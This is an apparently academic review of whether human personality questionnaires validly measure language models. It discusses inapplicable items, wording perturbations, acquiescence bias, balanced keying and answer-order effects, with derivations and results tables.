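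Recording refusals as the midpoint, as Sühr and colleagues did, would give that last respondent 2.5, which is no better justified. A person who skips a question usually has an answer they would have given, but a model may have no such answer about parties, in which case no substitute score is correct.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, found even more invalid answers with a larger collection of 21 scales and 777 questions. When they gave six models the original scales without added instructions, an average of only 70.12% of answers were valid, ranging from 49.94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87.26% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They attribute the invalid answers to replies that an AI assistant cannot do something, such as attend parties, and replies that both options have their merits.

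The newer Claude models in Shao and colleagues' study left only about 3% of items unresolved. Items about parties were no more relevant to these models than to earlier ones, but the prompts and the retry rule were different, and the training probably was too. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the items apply. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024) points out that being able to calculate a mean from a model's output doesn't make the mean meaningful.

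Xie and colleagues also machine-translated the scales from English into seven languages, and two researchers checked samples. For this comparison they used a modified prompt, which the models answered more often. They report that scores on 43 of 112 subscales differed from the English scores by between 5% and 20.2% of the maximum score. Russian answers were 8.2% higher on extraversion, and Japanese answers were 6.4% lower on a test of optimism. The largest shift was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love.

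If these answers were self-description, an assistant's self-worth would depend more on God in Arabic than in English, which is hard to believe. The answers fit better as descriptions of the people who write in each language, and Xie and colleagues expected such shifts because training texts in different languages reflect different cultures. But the translations may be partly responsible, since a translated item does not always mean quite the same as the original.

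### Small changes of wording

So far the doubt has been whether an item applies to a model. Another is whether the model responds to what the item means. In an earlier study, ratings of 464 moral scenarios by people and by GPT-3.5 had correlated at .95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this was because the scenarios closely resembled text in the training data. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that the sentence looked much the same but meant something else. They then had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both. These are four of the scenarios, with the average ratings before and after the change:

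| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

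Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, and their ratings of the original and altered versions correlated at .54. The models' ratings moved by 0.42 to 1.25 points, with correlations from .80 for Llama 3.1 70B to .99 for GPT-4o-mini. One of the four, Centaur, is a version of that Llama model that other researchers had trained on about ten million human responses from psychological experiments. It did about as badly as the original. (For Llama and Centaur the difference from the human correlation was not statistically significant, but a regression analysis did show that the changes affected their ratings differently from people's.)

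Schröder and colleagues go too far in concluding that models generalise from similarity of text rather than of meaning. GPT-4o-mini's rating of the traps changed by more than two points, and all four models are now old; a current one would very likely notice the mosquito. Their method is still worth copying, because agreement with people on familiar items is weak evidence that a model understands the items, and Big Five items are very familiar. A researcher could change "Trust others", an agreeableness item, to "Trust otters". If a model's answers barely changed across a whole set of such edits, we could learn little about its personality from its original answers.

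### Whether an item has to be true of the respondent

Defenders of the tests can reply that an item does not have to be literally true of a respondent, as long as the answers predict something. Human testing offers a precedent in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, built around 1940. Its developers chose items mainly because psychiatric patients answered them differently from other people, rather than for what the items seemed to be about.

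The items a model does not answer can help identify it. Shao and colleagues' classifiers identified the right model about 67% to 78% of the time from the pattern of unresolved answers alone, compared with 11% for guessing. However, this result does not show how extraverted the model is.

The reply justifies using an item, but not keeping the name of the trait. Suppose that ratings of "I am the life of the party" predicted how long a model's answers are. The item would then be a workable measure of long-windedness in models. But calling the score "extraversion" would imply that the model also does the other things extraverts do, and researchers would have to show each of these separately. The link could also easily break in the next version of the model, because the item's content helps to explain why it predicts sociable behaviour in people, but not why it would predict the length of a chatbot's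 answers.

The evidence is mixed on whether these tests predict how a model behaves. Zierahn and colleagues cite studies in which prompting a model to have a personality changed its essays or its risk-taking, and others in which self-reported traits did not consistently predict honesty or sycophancy. Better items may not be enough to fix this, since *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a mismatch between self-reports and behavior even with items written for models. Zierahn and colleagues see a more modest use for the human tests, as a standard vocabulary for how models come across to the people who work with them. For that use, an item would only have to describe the impression a model makes.

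## Reversed items and response bias

Someone who agrees with "I am the life of the party" should disagree with "I keep in the background". Personality scales include such opposites because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is around 10%. On an extraversion scale with only forward-keyed items, someone who habitually agrees scores as a strong extravert. If half the items are reverse-keyed, agreeing raises the score on one half and lowers it on the other, so the effect cancels out. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) credits this design, called a balanced key, to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who wrote about it in 1946.

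A balanced key also lets researchers measure the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. When they measured it in language models, they found some of the strongest evidence against interpreting a model's scores the way we interpret a person's.

### The agree-bias experiment

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave the 50-item IPIP test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared the answers with 1,015,342 records from people who had taken it online. They calculated each respondent's "agree bias" by recoding the reverse-keyed items and subtracting their average from the average of the forward-keyed items. It averaged close to zero in people. A program that always chose 5 would average 5 on the forward-keyed items and 6 − 5 = 1 on the recoded ones, so its agree bias would be 4.

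GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, larger than that of 89% of people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached 1.5, and fewer than 0.5% of people had a bias that large. Sühr and colleagues suggested that this bias might come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which human raters compare a model's replies, because raters may prefer models that agree with them.

All three models are now obsolete, and three are too few to show whether models differ mainly in their traits or in how they use the answer scale. A much larger study examined that question in 2026.

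### Separating a trait from a bias

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff, begins with a simple model of how respondent *i* answers item *j*:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The midpoint of the scale is *m*, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait θ is measured on the same scale as the answers. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias *b* pushes every answer in the same direction, whatever the item is about, and ε is noise.

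Over many items the noise averages out. A respondent's mean answers to the forward-keyed and the reverse-keyed items, before any recoding, are then

$$\bar R_f = \theta + b \qquad\qquad \bar R_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

The trait moves the two means in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction. Half their difference therefore gives an estimate of the trait, and half their sum gives an estimate of the bias:

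$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f - \bar R_r) \qquad\qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - m$$

The agree bias from 2023 is exactly twice b̂. Recoding turns the reversed mean into 6 − R̄_r, so the agree bias is R̄_f − (6 − R̄_r) = R̄_f + R̄_r − 6. GPT-4's agree bias of 0.6 means that its answers were on average 0.3 points too high, and the other two models' agree bias of 1.5 means that theirs were 0.75 points too high.

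Now compare an extravert who has no bias (θ = 4, b = 0) with a yea-sayer of average extraversion (θ = 3, b = 1):

| | Extravert | Yea-sayer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Reverse-keyed items, as answered | 6 − 4 + 0 = 2 | 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Reverse-keyed items, recoded | 4 | 2 |
| Score on a balanced scale | 4 | 3 |

An extravert and a yea-sayer both score 4 on forward-keyed items, so those items alone cannot distinguish them. The extravert also scores 4 on reverse-keyed items and on an equal mix, while the yea-sayer scores 2 on reverse-keyed items and 3 on the mix. A researcher could therefore produce any of the yea-sayer's scores by choosing the items. Meyer and colleagues use the term *response orthogonality* for the proportion of items on which trait and bias push answers in opposite directions. In practice this is the proportion of reverse-keyed items,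 and an instrument is fully orthogonal when half its items are reverse-keyed.

The program that ticks "agree" for every statement gets exactly the midpoint on a balanced scale. More generally, if a respondent gives the same answer *c* to every item and a proportion *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the recoded score is

$$m + (1 - 2p)(c - m)$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent who always answers 5 scores 5 if no items are reversed and 4 if a quarter are. A balanced questionnaire, with half its items reversed, is better because it does not produce a high score for a trait that this respondent's answers give no evidence of.

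### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models the IPIP-NEO-300, which has 60 items for each Big Five trait, between 40% and 60% of them reversed. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, a Gemini and a Grok. They treated each model as one respondent, presented each item in a fresh context and turned off random token sampling where they could. They compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people.

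They then looked at how the forward and reversed means vary together across respondents. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means is σ_b² − σ_θ², the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Each mean has a variance of σ_b² + σ_θ². Dividing one by the other gives the correlation ρ, and solving for the bias gives its share of the systematic variance:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} \qquad\qquad \pi = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

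If respondents differ only in the trait, ρ is −1 and the bias share π is zero. If they differ only in bias, ρ is +1 and π is 100%. These are the correlations:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |
| All 56 models | .73 | .64 | .81 | .61 | .68 |
| 51 models whose answers varied | .63 | .57 | .74 | .55 | .59 |

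People who agreed more with forward-keyed items agreed less with reversed ones, as they should, whereas models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other. The bias share is 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Four had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the fifth had 30 billion. Leaving out all five lowers the models' bias share only to about 78–87%.

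Reversed items often contain a "not", and language models sometimes handle negation badly, so errors with negation might have produced the correlations. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only reversed items without a "not". None of the five correlations changed by more than .08.

Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The size of the bias correlated with the logarithm of the number of parameters at between −.14 and −.25, depending on the trait, and never significantly. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, though the difference was statistically significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their forward and reversed means still correlated positively, though less strongly. With only ten models, this correlation is very imprecise.

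### How bias can pass for reliability

A response bias also affects Cronbach's alpha and other measures of internal consistency, because a respondent who tends to agree will give similar answers to all items of the same keying. The model makes it possible to calculate how much. After recoding, two items with the same keying have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², and two with opposite keying have σ_θ² − σ_b². In a long scale where a proportion *p* of the items is reversed, the average covariance is approximately

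$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

Response bias raises a questionnaire's internal consistency as much as a trait of the same variance would when no items are reversed. When half the items are reversed, bias adds nothing, and only the trait can make the items consistent with each other.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments that measure willingness to take risks, for which they had answers from 1,507 people. Some are questionnaires and others are tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. Tasks can be reversed just as questionnaire items can. If the riskier lottery is option B in some problems and option A in others, a respondent who likes risk will switch between the letters, while one who simply prefers B will keep choosing B.

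Across all 29 instruments, the models' average correlation between items fell as the proportion of reversed items rose (r = −.95). On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation was .61 and alpha ranged from .85 to .96, which most psychologists would take as evidence of a very reliable scale. On balanced instruments, the correlation was near zero and alpha became negative, reaching −.52 on one task. This is about what the formula predicts. If bias makes up 81–90% of the systematic variance, as it did on the personality test, a correlation of .61 should fall to between .06 and .12.

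The relationship also held when the models could see their earlier answers, when the researchers read token probabilities instead of written answers, and when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Across ten such conditions, r stayed between −.83 and −.95. Splitting the open models at the median size of 7.5 billion parameters changed r by no more than .09. The 29 instruments differ in more than their keying, so the correlation alone does not prove that keying is the cause, but it is so strong that other differences are unlikely to explain much of it.

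Any study that reports a high alpha for models on a scale with few reversed items may therefore have measured mostly bias.

### What a bias share of 90% means

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles of models are products of the instrument rather than properties of the models. The bias share alone cannot support this, because it is a ratio of two variances. Suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 points in both people and models. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.9 in people, their bias share is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81) = 10%. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.1 in models, their share is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90%. These shares are close to the published figures, but the models in this example are no more biased than the people. Their share is higher only because they differ less from one another on the trait.

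Models may plausibly differ little in their traits, since companies train them towards similar ideals and the scores of the nine models that Shao and colleagues tested varied less than people's. If every model had an agreeableness of exactly 4.5, the bias share would be 100%, but it would still be correct to call each of them agreeable. The low consistency on balanced scales is ambiguous in the same way, because it also depends on how much the models differ in the trait.

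The size of the bias in each model is better evidence. Meyer and colleagues averaged it over the 14 scales and tasks that contained reversed items. The result was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open models, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.99. So the open models were biased, and a lack of variety in their traits cannot explain it. Their trait estimates also clustered near the midpoint of the scale on all five traits, as happens when answers depend little on content.

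The case is weaker for proprietary models. On the personality test, their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell somewhere in between on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues report that even these models look more biased than people when compared with the average person, whose answers are the mean of everyone's. They prefer this standard because averaging removes noise. The comparison with the median person is fairer, because averaging also removes real biases (a yea-sayer and a nay-sayer average out to someone with no bias) and the noise on this test is fairly small. If chance moves a single answer by about one point, then with some 30 items keyed in each direction it moves the estimate of a person's bias by only about 0.13.

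The full panel's results apply more to small models than to the ones most people use. Half of the open models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and only ten of the 56 respondents were proprietary.

The effect of bias also depends on the test, and on a nearly balanced one it barely changes the score. The neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO-300 has 27 reversed items out of 60, so a bias of half a point moves the final score by (1 − 2 × 0.45) × 0.5 = 0.05 points. For a capable model on this test, the score may well be a fair summary of its answers. The conclusion about artifacts applies fully to scales where most items are scored in the same direction, including many of the risk scales. The models' average bias was 0.51 on the risk scales, compared with 0.30 on the personality scales.

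There is also some evidence that models differ in more than bias. In Shao and colleagues' study, models differed more on social dominance, the preference for some groups ranking above others, than on most other traits, and Kimi-K2 scored highest. The scale has equal numbers of forward and reversed items, so a uniform bias would cancel out. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the other models scored far below the midpoint. A model whose answers depended less on content would score closer to the midpoint and therefore appear the most dominant. Kimi-K2's answers were also less repeatable than those of most other models.

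In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models, all but one with at least 20 billion parameters, rate over 100,000 words on 14 qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness, which produced 74.9 million ratings. They split the variance into what all models agree on about a word, each model's overall tendency to rate high or low, each model's specific reactions to individual words, and noise. The specific reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word is. A model's deviations on one quality were also best predicted by its own deviations on the others. An overall tendency to rate high or low cannot produce this pattern, but some of it may still reflect response style, because a model that uses the ends of the scale more will deviate upwards on some words and downwards on others.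 Models do seem to have stable peculiarities, although nothing in these data connects them to the Big Five.

### A bias in both directions

In the larger panel, some models answered too high and others too low, so the bias is not all acquiescence, as Sühr and colleagues' term "agree bias" suggests. Training that rewards agreement with the user should have pushed all the models towards agreeing. In the lottery tasks, where there is nothing to agree with, the bias is a preference for a letter or a position. Each model's bias kept roughly the same direction and size across the scales of one inventory, so it is not random, but it was less stable between questionnaires and tasks.

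A wish to look good does not explain it either. A respondent who wants to seem calm will deny worrying and claim to keep cool, just as a calm respondent would. In the model above, this bias therefore counts as trait, and a balanced key does not remove it. Meyer and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Studies of yes/no questions also disagree about the direction of the bias. Braun had five models, including GPT-4o, answer questions about legal texts in several wordings, and concluded that in English they leaned towards "no", even when the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means agreement. But the paper's counts show that four of the five models leaned towards "yes". A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so for 3,394 English questions the two wordings together should produce 3,394 yeses. Llama 3.3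 70B gave 1,289 + 3,125 = 4,414, which is 30% too many. Three other models gave 20% to 28% too many, and GPT-4o gave 2% too few. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the models chose the second option in a neutral version of the question. This is correct for "Do you agree?", but a "no" to "Do you disagree?" corresponds to the first option.

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5, up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and asked both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. Every model leaned towards "no" in every language. On average, models supported a verdict 22 percentage points less often when the question named that verdict than when it named the opposite one. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a test of reasoning about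 probabilities, found some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no".

A model can be biased toward "no" for several reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them by independently varying the question's wording, the order of the options and their labels, over 1.35 million trials with ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its place in the list, with no sign of a preference for rejection itself. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased, at −0.08, but when neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no", it showed a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. This is much closer to human acquiescence, and the usual check of reversing the question had missed it.

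The same models were far more consistent when they rated the options on a numerical scale. Their ratings typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions of a question, also on a scale from −1 to 1. Results from yes/no questions therefore probably exaggerate the problem for questionnaires with five or more answer options.

### Reversed wording in human surveys

Reversed items also cause problems. People skim, and some miss a "not" or fail to notice that a statement has changed direction. Suppose that a tenth of respondents answer a reversed item as if it were a forward one. For them, the relationship between that item and the forward-keyed items has the wrong sign, so the overall covariance shrinks to 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of what it should be. The reversed items then fit the rest of the scale less well because of misreading, not because of a problem with the trait.

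In human data, consistency falls as the proportion of reversed items rises. Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −.41 across the 29 instruments, with a confidence interval from −.68 to −.05. Psychologists have often taken this kind of decline as evidence that reversed items are less valid. Meyer and colleagues point out that some of it may be a correction, because people have response biases too, and these inflate the consistency of scales without reversed items. By the formula above, a bias share of 9–16% should make consistency fall by 9–16% between a scale with no reversed items and a balanced one. A larger decline would have to come from misreading, poor items or other differences between the instruments.

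Response bias in people is large enough to affect how tests are built. Sühr and colleagues report that the developers of the BFI-2 had to add a separate factor for acquiescence before their model of people's answers reached an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit.

Misreading also makes models' answers harder to interpret. If a respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias answers every reversed item as if it were a forward one, both means are 4, as they were for the yea-sayer in the table, and the formulas return a trait of 3 and a bias of 1. The half-sum therefore cannot distinguish a respondent who agrees with everything from one who misses the reversal.

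Comparing several traits can help distinguish misreading of reversed items from a tendency to agree with any statement. An agreeable, calm respondent who misreads reversed items will answer them too high for agreeableness and too low for neuroticism, so the apparent bias changes sign between traits. A respondent who tends to agree with everything is biased upwards on both. The biases in Meyer and colleagues' panel were fairly stable across one inventory, so misreading is probably not the main explanation there. Their check for negation is less decisive, because an item can be reversed without containing a "not".

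### Models released later in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the 56-model study on the newest models, but several later studies tested part of it. In the largest, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 47 models answered 68 questions about work and organisational change as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. Eleven of the models were recent releases, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The study measured acquiescence with the same half-sum as b̂, scaled by the standard deviation among 263 real employees. The median model was only 0.21 standard deviations above the human average.

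Models with large biases in opposite directions could still produce that median, so it does not contradict Meyer and colleagues. A clearer weakness is that the models' answers differed less between forward and reversed items. The gap between the mean answers was 1.20 points in the median model and 2.00 in people. The models agreed less than people with forward-keyed items and more with reversed ones. They chose the midpoint for 38% of their answers, compared with 21% in people, and the ends of the scale for 3%, compared with 27%. In the terms used above, this is mostly a weaker trait, with little overall bias. The models may have answered cautiously because they were given only eleven facts about the employee they were playing. They also gave all 68 answers in a single reply, which makes consistency easier than answering in fresh contexts.

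Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each answer option and writes no text. Most of these agreed more than people did, and in about half of them the extra agreement came mainly from reversed items, which suggests misreading. Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", where people averaged 1.86. Its gap between forward and reversed items was only 0.21 points, so it treated most of the reversed statements as if they were positive. Solar Decide Flash agreed far more than people with both kinds of item, which is the pattern expected from yea-saying.

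Language models still contradict themselves on opposite personality items. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer as people who had been described to them, and counted how often they agreed with both or disagreed with both of two opposite statements. People did so about 8% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 21% and Qwen3.8-27B 24%, the highest rate of the nine. Scout also gave the same answer to a repeated item 93% of the time, compared with 73% for people. A model can therefore repeat its answers more reliably than a person and still contradict itself more often, so a test of stability can't replace reversed items.

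*Sensitivity or Criterion?* found equally large differences among 16 models asked whether an action was wise. Seven kept the same stance under all three reversed wordings, one of which asked whether the action was a mistake. Four (three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B) reversed their stance every time, so their original answers mainly reflected a bias toward one answer word.

A model's age doesn't predict whether it will show response bias. In Huang's comparison, Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but without reasoning it was biased toward particular words, positions and labels at the same time. Researchers therefore need to measure the bias again for each model and setting. They can do this with existing data by reporting the forward and reversed means separately instead of only the recoded total.

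## Answer labels, their order and the number of scale points

Response bias can be a preference for a particular answer label as well as a tendency to agree. If a model tends to choose the letter A whatever the question, it will usually agree with items when option A is "agree" and disagree when option A is "disagree", so its score depends on which answer the researcher labeled A.

The layout of a form affects people too. The survey methodologist Roger Tourangeau and his colleagues divided answering into four steps, which Vera Pichardo (2026) summarises in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*. Respondents understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and match it to the scale. Someone who reads "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" might remember last month's wedding and decide that she talked to quite a few guests. She then has to choose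 between "moderately accurate" and "mostly accurate".

Labels can change this last step. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, cite a 1991 experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when its points ran from −5 to +5 than when they ran from 0 to 10, even though the end labels were the same. People took a negative number to mean the opposite of a quality, and a low positive one to mean its absence. The order of the options seems to matter less on personality tests. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* cites two studies in which reversing the order made no difference to people's scores.

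A model that replies with a single letter need not go through the four steps. Its answer depends on everything that affects its next-token probabilities, including the meaning of the item, the position of each option and how common the letter A is in written English. A model that reasons in writing first can come closer to following the steps, but it still has to finish with a label.

### How a preference for a letter changes a score

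Suppose that, based only on the meaning of the item about parties, a model would give the five options, from "not at all accurate" (1) to "very accurate" (5), the probabilities in the second column below. Suppose also that labeling an option A doubles its probability, and that the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1.

| Scale point | Meaning alone | A = "not at all accurate" | A = "very accurate" |
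|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | .18 | .09 |
| 2 | .20 | .18 | .18 |
| 3 | .40 | .36 | .36 |
| 4 | .20 | .18 | .18 |
| 5 | .10 | .09 | .18 |
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.82 | 3.18 |

If all four items of an extraversion scale were forward-keyed and worked like this one, reversing only the order of the answer options would move the model from the 46th to the 65th percentile of the 256 people in the Mini-IPIP norm sample.

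The letter has less effect when the model strongly favors one option for its meaning. If "mostly accurate" had a probability of .90 and the other options .025 each, the same preference for A would move the mean by only 0.10 points instead of 0.36. A large order effect is therefore also a sign that the item had little influence on the answer.

A balanced key helps here as well. The response bias *b* from the previous section can be split into a part that follows the meaning of the options, *b*<sub>agree</sub>, and a part that follows their letters or positions, *b*<sub>order</sub>. Reversing the options changes the sign of the second part only. For a respondent with trait level θ, the expected scores after recoding are:

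| | Usual order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items | θ + *b*<sub>agree</sub> + *b*<sub>order</sub> | θ + *b*<sub>agree</sub> − *b*<sub>order</sub> |
| Reverse-keyed items | θ − *b*<sub>agree</sub> − *b*<sub>order</sub> | θ − *b*<sub>agree</sub> + *b*<sub>order</sub> |

Each column averages to θ, so a balanced scale cancels a uniform letter preference even if the researcher never reverses the options. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, averaging over both option orders removes the letter preference but leaves the tendency to agree.

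### What reversing and shuffling showed

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave the classic demonstration that answer letters affect models' survey responses, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which asks about facts such as a person's sex, health insurance and job. They read the models' probabilities for the answer letters and repeated each question with the answers in different orders, using every possible order where they could. A model without a letter preference should then choose A in 1/*k* of cases, where *k* is the number of options. Every model differed substantially from this rate, and models with up to a few billion parameters chose A almost regardless of the question.

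Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the letters separately from the positions and found that the letter usually mattered more than the position. When they replaced B with I, small models preferred I, probably because I is even more common than A as the first word of an English sentence. Labels such as R, S and N weakened the letter preference somewhat, but the models' preference for certain positions then grew.

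Once the researchers averaged over the orders of the answer options, models without chat training gave every option nearly the same probability. Equal probabilities are defensible for a question about an unknown person's sex, but not for one about whether the person gave birth in the past year. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to equal probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions. This undermines the common practice of interpreting survey results by finding the group whose answers a model's most resemble, because a model that spreads its answers evenly will look most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided.

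*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) follows up a 2024 study in which Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models for five response biases known from human surveys. They also made three kinds of change to the questions, such as adding typing errors, that do not affect people's answers. None of the models behaved like people. Some answers moved in the opposite direction from the human bias, and others changed because of the typing errors.

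The later study also used nine models. It took 62 questions on values from the World Values Survey and asked each version of a question 25 times. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, with increases ranging from 5% to about 2,000%. People tend to prefer early options in written surveys and late ones in spoken surveys, so the resemblance to people that the title claims is only partial. It is also unclear whether the last position or the number attached to it caused the effect, because the paper describes the reversal as renumbering the options, but its example keeps each option's old number.

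Larger models were more stable. Reversing the options left the distribution of answers exactly the same on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 50% for Llama 3.3 70B, but on none for Llama 3.2 1B. Adding or removing a midpoint left it unchanged on 55% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 60% for Llama 3.3 70B and 3% for Llama 3.2 1B. Some change is reasonable in that case, since a new midpoint may be the best answer.

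### Models describing themselves

These surveys asked about facts and values, not personality. The experiment in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* concerned self-description. It used 300 Big Five items, and one of its prompts asked for a number from 1 to 5, with 1 for "agree" and 5 for "disagree". Another version swapped the two. These are ChatGPT's mean scores in 2023:

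| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 = agree | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
| 5 = agree | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

If a high score stands for agreement in both rows, as the comparison requires, we can recover the numbers ChatGPT gave in the first version by subtracting each score from 6. They averaged 3.43 for openness, 3.53 for extraversion and 3.48 for neuroticism, almost the same as in the second version. ChatGPT gave numbers around 3.5 either way, even though the researchers had reversed what they meant. (If the first row contains the raw numbers instead, ChatGPT's answers were consistent and the apparent shift is a scoring error.)

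The study probably exaggerates the effect on trait scores. With another prompt, Llama 2 13B scored 4.0 on neuroticism, with a standard deviation of zero across 60 items, and nearly 4 on every other trait. A model that answers "moderately accurate" to every item gets this result if nobody recodes the reverse-keyed items. With recoding, a uniform shift of 1.03 points in the answers would change the neuroticism score by only about 0.10 points, because the scale has nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

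Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LMLPA*, also reversed the options of the Big Five Inventory. The weighted kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.401, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Song and colleagues found that when a model's answers did stay the same under reversal, the model had often chosen the same option for nearly every item. A researcher who checks only for this stability would therefore approve a model that ignores the questions.

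### Models rating texts

Most of these models are obsolete. The largest 2026 experiment on scale design tested newer ones, but it had them rate texts rather than themselves. This isolates the step of mapping a judgement to an answer on the scale fairly well, because the text the model is given contains the evidence for the judgement.

Jo and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to rate 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. They used 16 scales, which differed in sign (for example −5 to +5 or 0 to 10), range (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and format (whole numbers only, or decimals too). To compare them, they converted each rating *r* on a scale from *a* to *b* to a number between 0 and 1:

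$$z = \frac{r-a}{b-a}$$

They then compared ratings of the same text on scales that differed in only one respect. "Category" in this table means the lower, middle or upper third of the scale.

| What changed | Average shift in *z* | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | .098 | 19.2% |
| Range | .098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | .085 | 20.3% |

A shift of a tenth of the scale is 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving the models a detailed rubric made almost no difference, and more reasoning reduced the shifts only slightly.

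Some of this is rounding. If the decimal ratings were spread evenly, rounding them to a three-point scale would move them by .125 on average, which accounts for most of the .146 that Jo and colleagues measured when they changed the format at that length. Rounding to a 21-point scale should move the ratings by only about .013, but they moved by .078. Random variation between runs probably explains part of the remainder, since the three open models ran at temperature 1 and the measure does not subtract the shift that would come from using the same scale twice.

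The effect of negative numbers on toxicity ratings is harder to dismiss. On scales that allowed decimals, the models put 47–52% of comments in the most toxic third when the scale had negative numbers, and 12–22% when it did not. They seem to have used 0 to mean "not toxic" on both kinds of scale, although the instructions reserved the lowest number for that. On a scale from −5 to +5, a harmless comment rated 0 gets a *z* of .5, which counts as moderately toxic. This resembles the human result from 1991. The same effect could occur in personality tests that run from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate", because accuracy, like toxicity, cannot fall below zero.

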